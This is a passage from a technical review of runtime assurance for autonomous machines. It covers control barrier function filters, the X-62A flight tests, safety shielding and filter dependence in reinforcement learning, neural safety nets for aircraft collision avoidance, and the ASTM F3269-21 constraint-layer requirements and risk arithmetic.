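The optimisation then has no solution. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests that engineers can run in advance to find where a permitted command exists. The tests apply to linear systems, but many machines are nonlinear.

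For other machines, designers can use a backup controller again. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a filter built around the states from which the backup controller would safely reach a backup set. The filter simulates the backup controller from the present state and applies a barrier condition to points along the simulated trajectory, including its end. With a suitable α, the backup controller's own command satisfies all these conditions, so the filter always has at least one command to choose, though it may never need to use that one.

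This guarantee requires a lot of computation. The filter has to calculate how the whole simulated trajectory would shift if the present state changed slightly. For a machine with *n* state variables, that means solving *n* + *n*² differential equations in each cycle, or 72 for an aircraft model with eight variables. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) warn that this may be too much for an aircraft's computer, and that certification rules may exclude software that solves large optimisation problems in flight.

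### Blending two commands

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid the optimisation by mixing the primary controller's command with the backup's. Their filter, called Guardrails, repeats four steps:

1. It simulates the backup from the present state for a fixed time.
2. It finds the smallest safety margin along that trajectory, *h*<sub>I</sub>, which also takes account of whether the trajectory ends inside the backup set.
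3. It converts the margin into a weight, λ = e<sup>−β*h*<sub>I</sub></sup>, where β is a positive number the designer chooses. If the margin is zero or negative, λ is 1.
4. It sends the actuators (1 − λ)*u*<sub>des</sub> + λ*u*<sub>b</sub>, where *u*<sub>b</sub> is the backup's command.

In the wall example at *x* = −50 and *v* = 9, the simulated vehicle stops 9.5 units short of the wall, so *h*<sub>I</sub> is 9.5. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.39 and a request for full acceleration drops to acceleration at 0.23. If the vehicle stopped only 1 unit short, λ would be 0.90 and the same request would become braking at 0.81.

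Singletary and colleagues proved that this mixture keeps the machine within the set of states from which the backup can recover. At the edge of that set the margin is zero, so λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The backup then keeps the machine in the set, because the set is forward invariant under it. The mixture also respects the actuators' limits, because a weighted average of two achievable commands is achievable. The theorem requires a backup that can hold the machine inside the backup set, and a model and controllers whose outputs do not jump as the state changes.

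Unlike the optimisation, the blend sets its weight from the machine's state alone, without testing whether the requested command is dangerous. Near a limit, the filter therefore also alters harmless requests.

### Flights on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues had already used the method on small quadrotors, one of which slowed from more than 100 km/h and stopped before reaching a geofence. In September 2024 they tested it on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for trying out experimental flight software. Working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School, they completed 14 test points over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base. As far as they know, no one had used control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before. A human pilot was the primary controller in these tests, although AI programs have flown the same aircraft. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever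 direction was shorter.

One test limited the load factor, the force the pilot feels as a multiple of gravity, to between 0.2 and 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested far more, Guardrails kept its own command within the limits, but the measured load overshot them by fractions of a g. In the team's model, the load follows the command with a simple lag and cannot overshoot, but the real aircraft's response is more complicated. The team suggests setting the limit on the command slightly lower or using a better model of the actuators. The test provides little evidence about barrier functions, because the software enforced the load limits by clamping the command to the permitted range.

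The altitude test did use the blend, with a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly through each in turn, but the aircraft stayed between them. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ dropped quickly when the pilot turned back from the ceiling. While the pilot was trying to fly below the floor, however, λ fluctuated and the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. The filter also began to intervene relatively far above the floor.

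In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary, and Guardrails banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the boundary. The pilot then commanded aggressive rolls towards the forbidden side for about 25 seconds, but with λ close to 1, the aircraft hardly responded.

The hardest tests combined all three kinds of limit. In one, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to avoid the geofence. A level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, which is just within the load limit. The pilot later rolled the other way and turned hard toward the geofence again while descending to the floor. Another test lasted ten minutes, with repeated attempts to break the limits. The aircraft did not cross the geofence or the floor in either test, though the load factor again slightly exceeded its limit.

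Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, so they evidently did not count the overshoots as failures. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that develops safety technology for autonomous robots, and so has an interest in the result. A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits tests the system harder than ordinary flying does, and the flights are good evidence that the blend can work on a real, fast aircraft, but fourteen test points are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

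The tests had other protections besides Guardrails. According to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*, a safety pilot is always aboard to disengage the test system, and the aircraft's original safety systems remain unmodified. Those systems cut off the experimental software abruptly. Gray, a safety pilot on earlier tests, told The Air Current that the cut-offs can be "disconcerting" but protect the aircraft very well. A smooth filter inside those systems could make cut-offs rarer while leaving the older protection in place.

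### Removing the oscillation

The bobbing near the altitude floor occurred because the pilot was pushing down while the backup pushed back. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced it by making λ rise more sharply near the limit or by choosing a more forceful backup. Either change would have taken more control from the pilot, which they preferred not to do.

van Wijk and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of the wall example and of an aircraft approaching a geofence at 200 metres per second. The blended filter kept the aircraft inside, but its weight swung between 0 and 1 and the aircraft rolled back and forth. Their remedy keeps the mixture but calculates the smallest backup weight that satisfies the barrier conditions. In the wall example at *x* = −50 and *v* = 9, that weight is about 0.47, which reduces full acceleration to 0.06, the same answer as the optimisation gives.

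A direct formula gives the weight, so the aircraft needs no optimisation software, and the filter solves 24 differential equations per cycle instead of 72. In the simulations, the oscillation disappeared. However, the filter is less flexible than a full optimisation because it can only mix the two commands and must use the same weight for roll and pull, even when changing one would be enough.

### When the model is wrong

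All these guarantees apply to a model of the machine. The X-62A model represented the aircraft as a point that always travels where its nose is pointing, and it left out wind and changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues cite successful work on drones and walking robots as evidence that such simple models can be good enough, but they acknowledge that the safety assurances depend on the model. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some flights, and they suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

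A small error can make a filter fail. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, added an unknown disturbance to the wall example that changed the acceleration by up to 0.08, or 8% of the vehicle's maximum. The standard backup-based filter, which did not account for the disturbance, let the vehicle cross the limit.

The simplest remedy is to assume the worst disturbance at all times. If guaranteed braking is only 0.92, the vehicle's highest safe speed 50 units from the wall falls from 10 to about 9.6. This loss is modest, but it grows with the size of the disturbance, and the lower limit restricts the primary controller even in calm conditions.

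To recover some of this freedom, van Wijk and colleagues estimate the disturbance during operation by comparing the vehicle's measured motion with the model's prediction. As the estimate improves, the filter reduces its margin. In their simulations, this kept the vehicle safe and allowed higher speeds than the worst-case filter. The method needs known limits on how large the disturbance can be and how quickly it can change. It also raises the number of equations to *n* + 2*n*², or 136 for an eight-variable aircraft.

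Another remedy is to tighten the barrier condition. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* subtracts a margin *c* from the predicted *h* before checking the condition. If the model overestimates the next *h* by at most *c*, any command that passes the tightened check also satisfies the true condition.

The margin makes the filter more restrictive, as the wall example shows. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.1, the filter without a margin permits an acceleration of 0.06 at *x* = −50 and *v* = 9. With *c* = 1, it requires braking at 0.5. Full braking holds the predicted *h* constant, so it satisfies the tightened condition only while *h* is at least 10. At *h* = 10, full braking stops the vehicle 5 units short of the wall. If a disturbance pushes *h* below 10, the filter has no permitted command, even though the vehicle can still stop.

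A filter therefore needs a rule for when the optimisation has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller ready, and van Wijk and colleagues hand control to theirs whenever this happens. This brings back the abrupt switch, but only as a last resort. The backup must be able to handle the disturbance that caused the problem.

Llanes and colleagues replace the single simulated trajectory with a box that contains every state the machine could reach under a bounded disturbance. They tested this on two 700-gram quadrotors whose primary controller ordered both to the same point. The filter ran 100 times a second and kept them apart. It had to evaluate *h* at every corner of the box, which has 256 corners for eight state variables and twice as many for each variable added. It allowed only for tiny disturbances, at most 0.0001 metres per second squared in the quadrotors'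 linear acceleration. The flight showed that the calculation is fast enough for a small computer, but not that the filter could guarantee separation in a gust.

Errors in measuring the machine's state cause similar trouble. If the vehicle at *x* = −50 is moving at 9.5 but its sensor reads 9, the filter permits a slight acceleration when it should require braking of at least 0.49. Control barrier functions require exact knowledge of the state, which real machines often lack. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) make the filter robust to such errors by adding a correcting term to the barrier condition. Designers can construct this term without knowing how large the errors are. So far, the method has been demonstrated in simulation.

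## Constraint layers around learned controllers

The safety proofs for switches and filters do not depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands, so they hold whether the commands come from a careful pilot, an untrained neural network or a saboteur. By contrast, testing a neural network covers only the situations tested.

The argument holds only if every command passes through the layer, so a second data link directly to the motors would invalidate it. The controller must also be unable to change the layer's code, its stored limits or its sensor readings. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running unverified controllers on dedicated hardware, so that a crash in one of them cannot bring down an operating system it shares with the monitor. A controller on separate hardware can still degrade the sensor readings by moving the machine, for instance by flying a drone under a bridge that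 blocks GPS. The layer has to keep the machine out of such places or intervene when the signal weakens.

A well-trained controller may also require a more accurate model in the constraint layer than a poorly trained one does. Training rewards performance, and the fastest route often runs along the edge of the safe set, where a small modelling error is enough to violate a limit.

### Shielding during training

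Reinforcement learning trains a controller, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. Its early actions are close to random, so a real robot that learned this way would crash often. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed a constraint layer, called a shield, that works both during and after training.

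Engineers write the safety limits for a shield in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. It can express a simple limit, such as a minimum water level in a tank, or a rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened. The engineers then build a simplified model of the environment with a finite number of states, and treat the model and the limits together as a game. In each turn the environment moves and then the system responds. The system loses if it ever reaches a forbidden state.

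A program finds every state from which the system can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does. These states are the game's equivalent of the safe set, and the shield blocks any action that would take the system out of them. The model can be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Either way, the safety guarantee applies from the first trial and does not depend on how well the agent has learned.

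*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such restrictions need not limit how good the agent can become, although engineers have often assumed that they do. The theorem concerns a perfect filter, which blocks a command only if it would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. Because this filter passes every safe action unchanged, the agent can still learn any safe behavior, including the best one. The best agent trained with the filter therefore earns as much reward in the long run as the best agent that never breaks a limit. The result requires the same filter to stay in place after training.

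### What happens when the filter is removed

An agent that always trains with a filter may never learn to be safe without one. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to test this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Some agents balanced a pendulum, and others docked one spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions. The docking agents started 100 to 150 metres away and had to arrive within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft drew closer. They repeated each set-up with ten random seeds and tested the trained agents with the filter on and off.

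Whether agents became dependent on the constraint layer varied with the task, the training algorithm and even the random seed. Deducting reward for each intervention made dependence less likely but did not prevent it.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison using a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The researchers tested each version in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives success rates from both studies. The figures from Hamilton and colleagues are for one algorithm and one type of Simplex filter.

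| Study | Task | Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton and colleagues | Pendulum | Filter only | 100% | 100% |
| | 2D docking | Filter only | 92% | 34% |
| | 2D docking | Filter and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| | 3D docking | Filter only | 50% | 44% |
| | 3D docking | Filter and penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Yang and colleagues | Navigation | Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| | Navigation | Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

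In the navigation test, an agent trained with neither the filter nor the safety reward succeeded 51.4% of the time, more often than an agent trained with the filter alone and tested without it. The safety reward penalised commands that broke the barrier condition or that the filter had to change. An agent trained with the safety reward but no filter succeeded 91.9% of the time, almost as often as one trained with both. In this task, agents therefore learned most of their safe behaviour from the reward, and the filter mainly prevented collisions during training.

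*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) explains how agents come to depend on a safety filter during training. Suppose an agent requests full speed towards another robot and the filter substitutes a gentle turn. The turn earns a good reward, which the training algorithm credits to the request for full speed. Many requests lead to the same corrected action, so the algorithm cannot tell the safe ones from the dangerous ones. The filter also prevents near-collisions, so the agent never practises getting out of them.

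In the hardest training scene, three simulated robots crossed an arena with four obstacles. Agents trained with a filter and a standard algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. Crediting rewards to the actions the robots had actually carried out reduced this to 8.0%, but with sixteen robots both versions collided in every episode. The team then generated artificial near-collisions, computed the filter's response to each, and trained the agents to imitate it. This version had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six set-ups with one or three robots, and collided in 7% of episodes with sixteen. Small quadrotors flying without a filter reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

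Gadipudi and colleagues also tested the method from CBF-RL on groups of robots with realistic inertia, and the robots collided in 23% to 67% of episodes. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the original method because they rebuilt it on a different learning algorithm, but it does show that success with one robot may not carry over to a group.

Removing the filter has practical benefits, because a central filter for twenty robots needs data from all of them and takes 16.9 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle. But it also replaces a guarantee with a measured collision rate. Even if the 1,800 episodes were all equally difficult, completing them without a collision would be consistent with a true rate of about one in 600. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of collision for robots without inertia, but they assume that their artificial training states cover the situations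 the robots will meet.

A learned controller that depends on its safety filter may succeed 99% of the time with the filter on and be nearly useless when the filter fails. This dependence is harmless while the filter works, but it matters to anyone counting on the controller's own skill as a backup. Designers can measure that skill only by testing the controller with the filter off, in simulation or somewhere a crash does no harm.

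### Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance is an unusual case in which engineers can check a network completely, because they already have the correct answers. ACAS X, the intended successor to the system that now warns airline pilots of nearby traffic, chooses its advice from tables. These hold a score, calculated in advance by the designers, for each possible instruction in each situation, and the system issues the instruction with the highest score. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the raw tables need hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB.

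A neural network can store an approximation of the tables in far less space, but an error could turn a pilot towards the other aircraft. A safety net corrects the errors in advance. Engineers build it in four steps:

1. They train a network to reproduce the tables, using every entry. Overfitting is no concern, because the aim is to memorise the tables.
2. They run the network on every entry and compare its instruction with the correct one.
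3. They store each entry that the network gets wrong, with the right answer, in a small list of exceptions.
4. In flight, the computer checks the list first. If the situation is on it, the computer uses the stored answer, and otherwise it uses the network's.

The combined system therefore matches the tables at every entry, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the list longer.

Christensen and colleagues tried this on two simplified open-source systems, one for turn instructions and one for climb and descent instructions. They varied the size and design of the networks to find the smallest total. Networks with three to five layers of about 50 to 100 nodes worked best, and training them on the winning instruction alone worked better than training them on all the scores.

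| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of exception lists | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Each answer took less than 0.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the system needs only one answer per second. The team concludes that safety nets would fit on current aircraft computers, and compares the totals of 4.76 and 222.83 MiB with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs.

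That comparison overstates the method's memory savings, because the 4 GiB belongs to a much larger table. These safety nets reproduce only the winning instruction at each entry, which fits in one byte. A plain list of these instructions would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the safety nets in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the larger safety net to about 20 MiB, but the plain list could also be packed more tightly. Compression might be worthwhile for the full ACAS X, which they estimate would have more than a billion states in each part of the turn system. They did not build a safety net of that size, and they warn against treating their figures as estimates for one.

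The guarantee also doesn't cover the states between table entries. The turn system has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, on average 9 degrees apart, and the computer rounds each real bearing to the nearest one. At a range of 20,000 feet, a rounding error of 4.5 degrees puts the other aircraft about 1,600 feet from its true position. The original systems interpolate between entries, so a safety net that matches them at every entry can still give a different instruction between entries.

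An earlier design by Damour and colleagues in 2021 covered the gaps by dividing the situations into 304,000 boxes and using verification software to test whether the network agreed with the table throughout each one. Any box that failed went on the exception list. This gives a stronger guarantee, but the team checked only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

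Both designs are proven to agree with a table, but not to keep the aircraft from colliding. Mehmood and colleagues point out that nobody had formally proved the original collision-avoidance logic correct. In their simulated F-16 encounters, a perfect copy of a table designed for two aircraft might have done no better than the compressed networks. Black-Box Simplex kept those aircraft apart by simulating the consequences of each plan, which a safety net does not do.

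### Safe steps and failed missions

A constraint layer that limits physical motion protects only against hazards in its model of the world. The humanoid robot that Yang and colleagues tested finds obstacles by grouping points from a depth camera and treating each group as a cylinder. A filter that used these cylinders would keep the robot away from each of them. But if the camera returned no points from a glass door, there would be no cylinder at the door, *h* would stay positive, and the filter would let the robot walk into the glass, even though the proof would still be correct for the detected obstacles. Gadipudi and colleagues' drones received their positions from a motion-capture system, so those flights did not test this kind of error either.

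A controller can also do harm while keeping every movement within the limits. A delivery vehicle can drive safely into an area it should not enter, or take a slow route that leaves too little fuel to finish. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a layer built to catch such plans. Engineers give it a list of required checkpoints, a goal, restricted areas and a fuel budget, alongside the usual limits on distance to other vehicles, time to collision and position on the road. For each command from the planner, the layer predicts several steps ahead and checks whether the vehicle would remain safe and could still complete the mission. If not, a fallback keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down.

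The team tested the layer in a driving simulator with deliberately faulty planners. The faults made the vehicle miss checkpoints, approach or enter restricted areas, or waste its budget. The team tested each method on the same 108 runs.

The vehicle completed 44% of its missions with no layer. A Simplex layer that enforced only driving safety left that rate at 44% and detected none of the mission faults, because none of its limits covered the mission. A monitor that checked the mission rules but did not look ahead detected 41% of the faults, usually too late, and the completion rate was still 44%. The predictive layer detected 59% of the faults and raised the completion rate to 73%. It also cut entries into restricted areas from 31% of runs to 15%.

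When the layer looked one step ahead, the success rate was 52%, with about 17 fallback activations per run. A four-step horizon raised the success rate to 72% and cut activations to about five per run, and longer horizons hardly helped. In runs without faults, the layer wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, with no clear pattern as the horizon grew. That rejection rate remains uncertain because the success rates in the fault-free runs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests there were very few runs.

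The predictive layer still failed in 30 runs. The fallback had activated in all 30, and in 24 the vehicle broke a driving-safety limit. Tsai and Hariri blame the fallback's limited ability to recover, especially in dense traffic. The monitor also contributes by design, because it predicts where the planner's command would lead but, unlike a Simplex monitor, does not check that the fallback could recover from there. It can therefore accept commands until recovery is no longer possible.

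In a smaller test, Tsai and Hariri replaced the faulty planner with a neural network trained for ordinary motorway driving. Over 36 runs in each condition, the network completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with the driving-safety layer and 75% with the mission layer. Its low completion rate alone is unsurprising because its training did not include visiting checkpoints. The result supports the claim that the mission layer can work without information about how the planner works.

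Several controllers can also cause harm together even when each one's decisions are reasonable separately. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) describe telephone networks in which one program adds capacity to speed up traffic while another removes it to save energy. Checking each decision alone would not reveal the conflict. They propose recording the assumptions behind every approved decision and rechecking the decision when those assumptions change. The proposal is a design with an initial formal model, and they have not yet evaluated it experimentally.

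Mission limits matter more when a language model commands a robot, because people can ask the model for almost anything. The model typically issues instructions such as "fetch the bottle", which other software turns into movements. A layer at the motors can limit speed and force under any instruction. It cannot distinguish pouring water into a glass from pouring bleach, because the movements are the same. A designer could add a rule about bleach, but the layer would then need a way to recognise bleach, and the list of such rules has no obvious end.

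### Monitors that are themselves learned

Designers can formally state limits on measured quantities, such as distance, speed or fuel, or on the order of a few known events. They can also require a network to match a finite table. Computing the safe set that goes with a limit is harder than stating the limit. Oh and colleagues note that standard methods for computing the largest safe set fail beyond about six state variables. Their simulated car had more than 40 measurements, so they trained one network to judge whether a state was safe and another to act as the backup controller.

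They used these networks in two filters. One used the first network's output, and the car still broke its limits a number of times during training, though less often than agents trained without a filter. The other simulated the learned backup and allowed a command only if the backup could then bring the car safely to a stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. As in Black-Box Simplex, an unverified backup can support a firm guarantee if its plan is reliably checked. The check was reliable here because the filter had an accurate simulation of the car, which would not be available for a real machine.

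Other designs use learned components throughout. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a trained network scores the safety of each action, and the filter searches for a nearby action with an acceptable score. If it finds none, a learned fallback takes over. The controller trains with this filter and learns to "cooperate with the filter" by avoiding unnecessary interventions. The filter stays in place after training. *FAITH* (2026) reports measured safety of 99.98% in one simulated environment and 100% in another for a controller trained through a fixed learned filter.

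These are good results for machines too complicated for exact methods, but they are success rates in tests, so the argument that a filter keeps the machine safe even with a hostile controller no longer applies. If the learned filter wrongly passes a dangerous action that earns a high reward, training will make the controller choose that action more often. Tests with an ordinary controller might never reveal the error, so designers also need to test a learned filter with controllers trained to defeat it.

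## What certifying the constraint layer establishes

A learned filter can only earn trust through tests, like the controller it guards. Engineers can instead build the constraint layer from conventional software and certify it, and a regulator may then accept less evidence about the primary controller. The argument for this exchange has five steps:

1. A safety assessment identifies a hazard, such as an aircraft leaving the runway, and sets the design assurance level that its severity requires.
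2. Engineers make the constraint layer responsible for preventing the hazard.
3. They build every part of the layer to the level that the primary controller would have needed without it.
4. They show that the layer can detect and prevent the hazard in all the conditions in which the aircraft may operate.
5. An error in the primary controller now leads to an intervention instead of an accident, so the consequences of an intervention determine the controller's level.

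In an example from Nagarajan and colleagues, a function would need Level A, so the components that bound it need Level A too. The same rigour is still required, but it applies to software simple enough to meet it. If an intervention is itself dangerous, such as hard braking on a busy runway, the primary controller's level cannot be much lower.

Aviation guidance already allowed a limited version of this. SAE's ARP4754A, a guide to developing aircraft systems, allows one function to be Level A and another to be as low as Level C if the two are independent and both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. Sha's pairing of Level C flight guidance with a Level A autopilot fits that rule. A neural network with no assurance level falls outside it, so its designer needs a regulator to accept a newer argument.

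### What the argument assumes

For every condition in which the primary controller may operate, Nagarajan and colleagues require a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose a drone's monitor works at up to 40 metres per second but its backup only at up to 30. The primary controller may then fly the drone no faster than 30 unless engineers build a better backup. The designer chooses which dimensions to examine, such as speed, control authority or sensor range. If nobody lists a dimension, such as the angle of the sun in TaxiNet's case, the designer will not see a gap there.

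The layer must also act in time. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard divided the total delay into the time needed to process sensor data, decide, start the backup and complete the recovery. If these take 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 2 seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres per second can travel 50 metres before it is safe, so the monitor has to trigger at least that far from the boundary.

Such thresholds are easy to get wrong. Slagel and colleagues consider a drone that must stay at least a distance *D* behind another. Both fly at speeds between *V*<sub>min</sub> and *V*<sub>max</sub>, the follower can brake at *A*, and the monitor takes a reading at least every τ seconds. The gap can shrink by (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)τ between readings and by a further (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)²/2*A* during braking, so the threshold should be *D* plus both. The condition printed in their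 paper simplifies to

*D* + (*V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>)²/2*A* − *A*τ²/2,

which gets smaller as readings become rarer. Take a speed difference of 10 metres per second, braking of 4 metres per second squared, half a second between readings and a *D* of 30 metres. The printed threshold is 42 metres, and from there the gap could close to 24.5. The correct threshold is 47.5 metres. The error may be confined to the printed text, because the proof software checks only the formula that someone enters into it. But an engineer who copied the printed threshold would build an unsafe monitor and believe that a formal proof supported it.

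Independence is harder to establish than timing, because faults can spread by many routes. In the draft architecture that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the monitor and switch read the primary controller's unassured output directly. The committee was debating whether to check the data first, so that a malformed message could not corrupt the monitor. If the controller and the layer share a power supply, its failure could also disable both. Certifying each part separately would not reveal this common-cause failure.

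The layer may use data from an uncertified sensor only after checking it. One method compares independently measured quantities with a model of how the aircraft behaves. If the GPS position jumps 100 metres in a second while the aircraft is flying at 30 metres per second, at least one reading is wrong. This method does not detect two false readings that are consistent with each other.

Finally, the backup must work whenever the monitor switches to it, including after the failure that triggered the switch. ASTM allows a human to be the backup. In one of its committee's examples, an autopilot that learns in flight is backed up by an automatic recovery function, and then by a pilot who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. This assumes that the pilot will notice the problem in time, which design assurance levels do not cover.

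### What ASTM F3269-21 requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21, was still the active edition in March 2026. The 2017 edition covered only unmanned aircraft, whereas the 2021 edition may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. It describes an architecture and the duties of each component, but designers and regulators have to settle much of the detail.

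| Component | Its duty under F3269-21 | Left to the applicant and regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Check incoming data and pass on only assured data | Which sensors to use and how to test their consistency |
| Safety monitor | Evaluate the aircraft, the primary controller or both continuously, and choose which function is in command | Where to set the thresholds and how much margin to allow |
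| Switch | Pass on the one output that the monitor has selected | How to integrate the hardware and software |
| Recovery function (the backup) | Produce outputs intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state | Whether to land, turn back, end the flight or do something else |
| Complex function (the primary controller) | None of the assurance required of the other components | How much testing it needs to do its job well |

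Designers set "predefined bounds", the limits within which the aircraft is safe, and derive the monitor's trigger thresholds from them. If the aircraft crosses a bound, the runtime assurance system has by definition failed, so the manufacturer cannot excuse the crossing by blaming the neural network.

To comply, an applicant derives requirements from the standard, writes them into the specification of the wider system, and then verifies and validates them by accepted engineering methods. The applicant also has to agree with the regulator on what counts as the wider system, which may be a whole aircraft or only its engine controls. A separate safety assessment, not the standard, sets the assurance level, which depends on the operation as well as the aircraft. The German Aerospace Center, for example, designed a cargo drone that would fly low over unpopulated land and end its flight if it crossed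 a geofence. Its failure would endanger far fewer people than an airliner's, so its operator would have less to prove.

ASTM lists two main benefits. Manufacturers can use commercial components whose source code or development records are unavailable, and they can save money and time by improving the primary controller during and after certification with few changes to the approval. Such upgrades are only safe if a worse controller cannot make the whole system much more dangerous, which depends on how often the constraint layer fails.

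### Missed commands and false interventions

A constraint layer can contribute to an accident by missing an unsafe command or by intervening when it should not. A simple estimate adds the two:

risk per hour = (rate of unsafe commands × chance that the monitor misses one) + (rate of false interventions × chance that one causes harm).

Suppose the primary controller issues an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of these commands. Missed commands cause 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. Suppose also that the layer intervenes falsely once in 10,000 hours, and one in 100 false interventions causes an accident. False interventions cause 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, ten times as many as missed commands cause.

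With these illustrative values, a tenfold cut in the unsafe commands the monitor misses would lower the total only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, while halving the false interventions would lower it to 6 × 10⁻⁷. A more sensitive monitor could make the aircraft less safe. If an earlier trigger halved the misses but tripled the false interventions, the total would rise to about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard told manufacturers to minimise nuisance activations, but the reasons it gave were users' confidence and efficiency, not the accidents such activations might cause.

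The formula also shows that safety is strictly independent of the primary controller only if the layer never fails. If an upgrade made unsafe commands 100 times more frequent, those the layer missed would cause 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour and become the main danger. A manufacturer who upgrades the controller therefore needs to watch how often the layer intervenes. Under the 2017 edition, repeated interventions in one mission were a possible sign that the primary controller was not working properly. According to 2016 work on light-aircraft autopilots, cited by Nagarajan and colleagues, designers also need not treat the controller entirely as a black box and can claim partial credit for assurance work already done on it.

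Multiplying the rate of unsafe commands by the chance of a miss is correct only if that chance applies when the controller issues unsafe commands. Suppose a monitor misses one hazard in 100,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in heavy rain, and it rains heavily for 1% of flying hours. Averaged over all flying hours, the chance of a miss is about 10⁻⁴. But if rain also impairs the primary controller, so that half of its unsafe commands occur in heavy rain, the chance of missing one is about 5 × 10⁻³. Missed commands would then cause 5 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, more than the false interventions cause.

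### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers once hoped to avoid having two programs fail on the same input by having separate teams write them. If each program failed on one input in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would fail on only one input in a million.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 random acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

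The programs were individually quite good, failing on an average of 0.07% of the inputs, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake. Several, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the specification required. Others had made different mistakes that happened to affect the same difficult inputs.

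In a further analysis, Knight and Leveson found that a majority vote among three programs still failed about 19 times less often than a single program, on average. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often.

The experiment shows that separate development alone does not justify multiplying failure rates. The programmers were students and the program was small, so it cannot show how strongly failures overlap in aircraft software. A safety monitor has a different and simpler task than the primary controller, which should reduce shared mistakes, but the same fog or sensor fault can still make both tasks harder.

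### A monitor that may be perfect

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), Bev Littlewood and John Rushby identify a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. The system has two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. The complex channel surely contains faults, so engineers estimate how often it fails. The simple channel may contain no faults, so they estimate the probability that it is imperfect.

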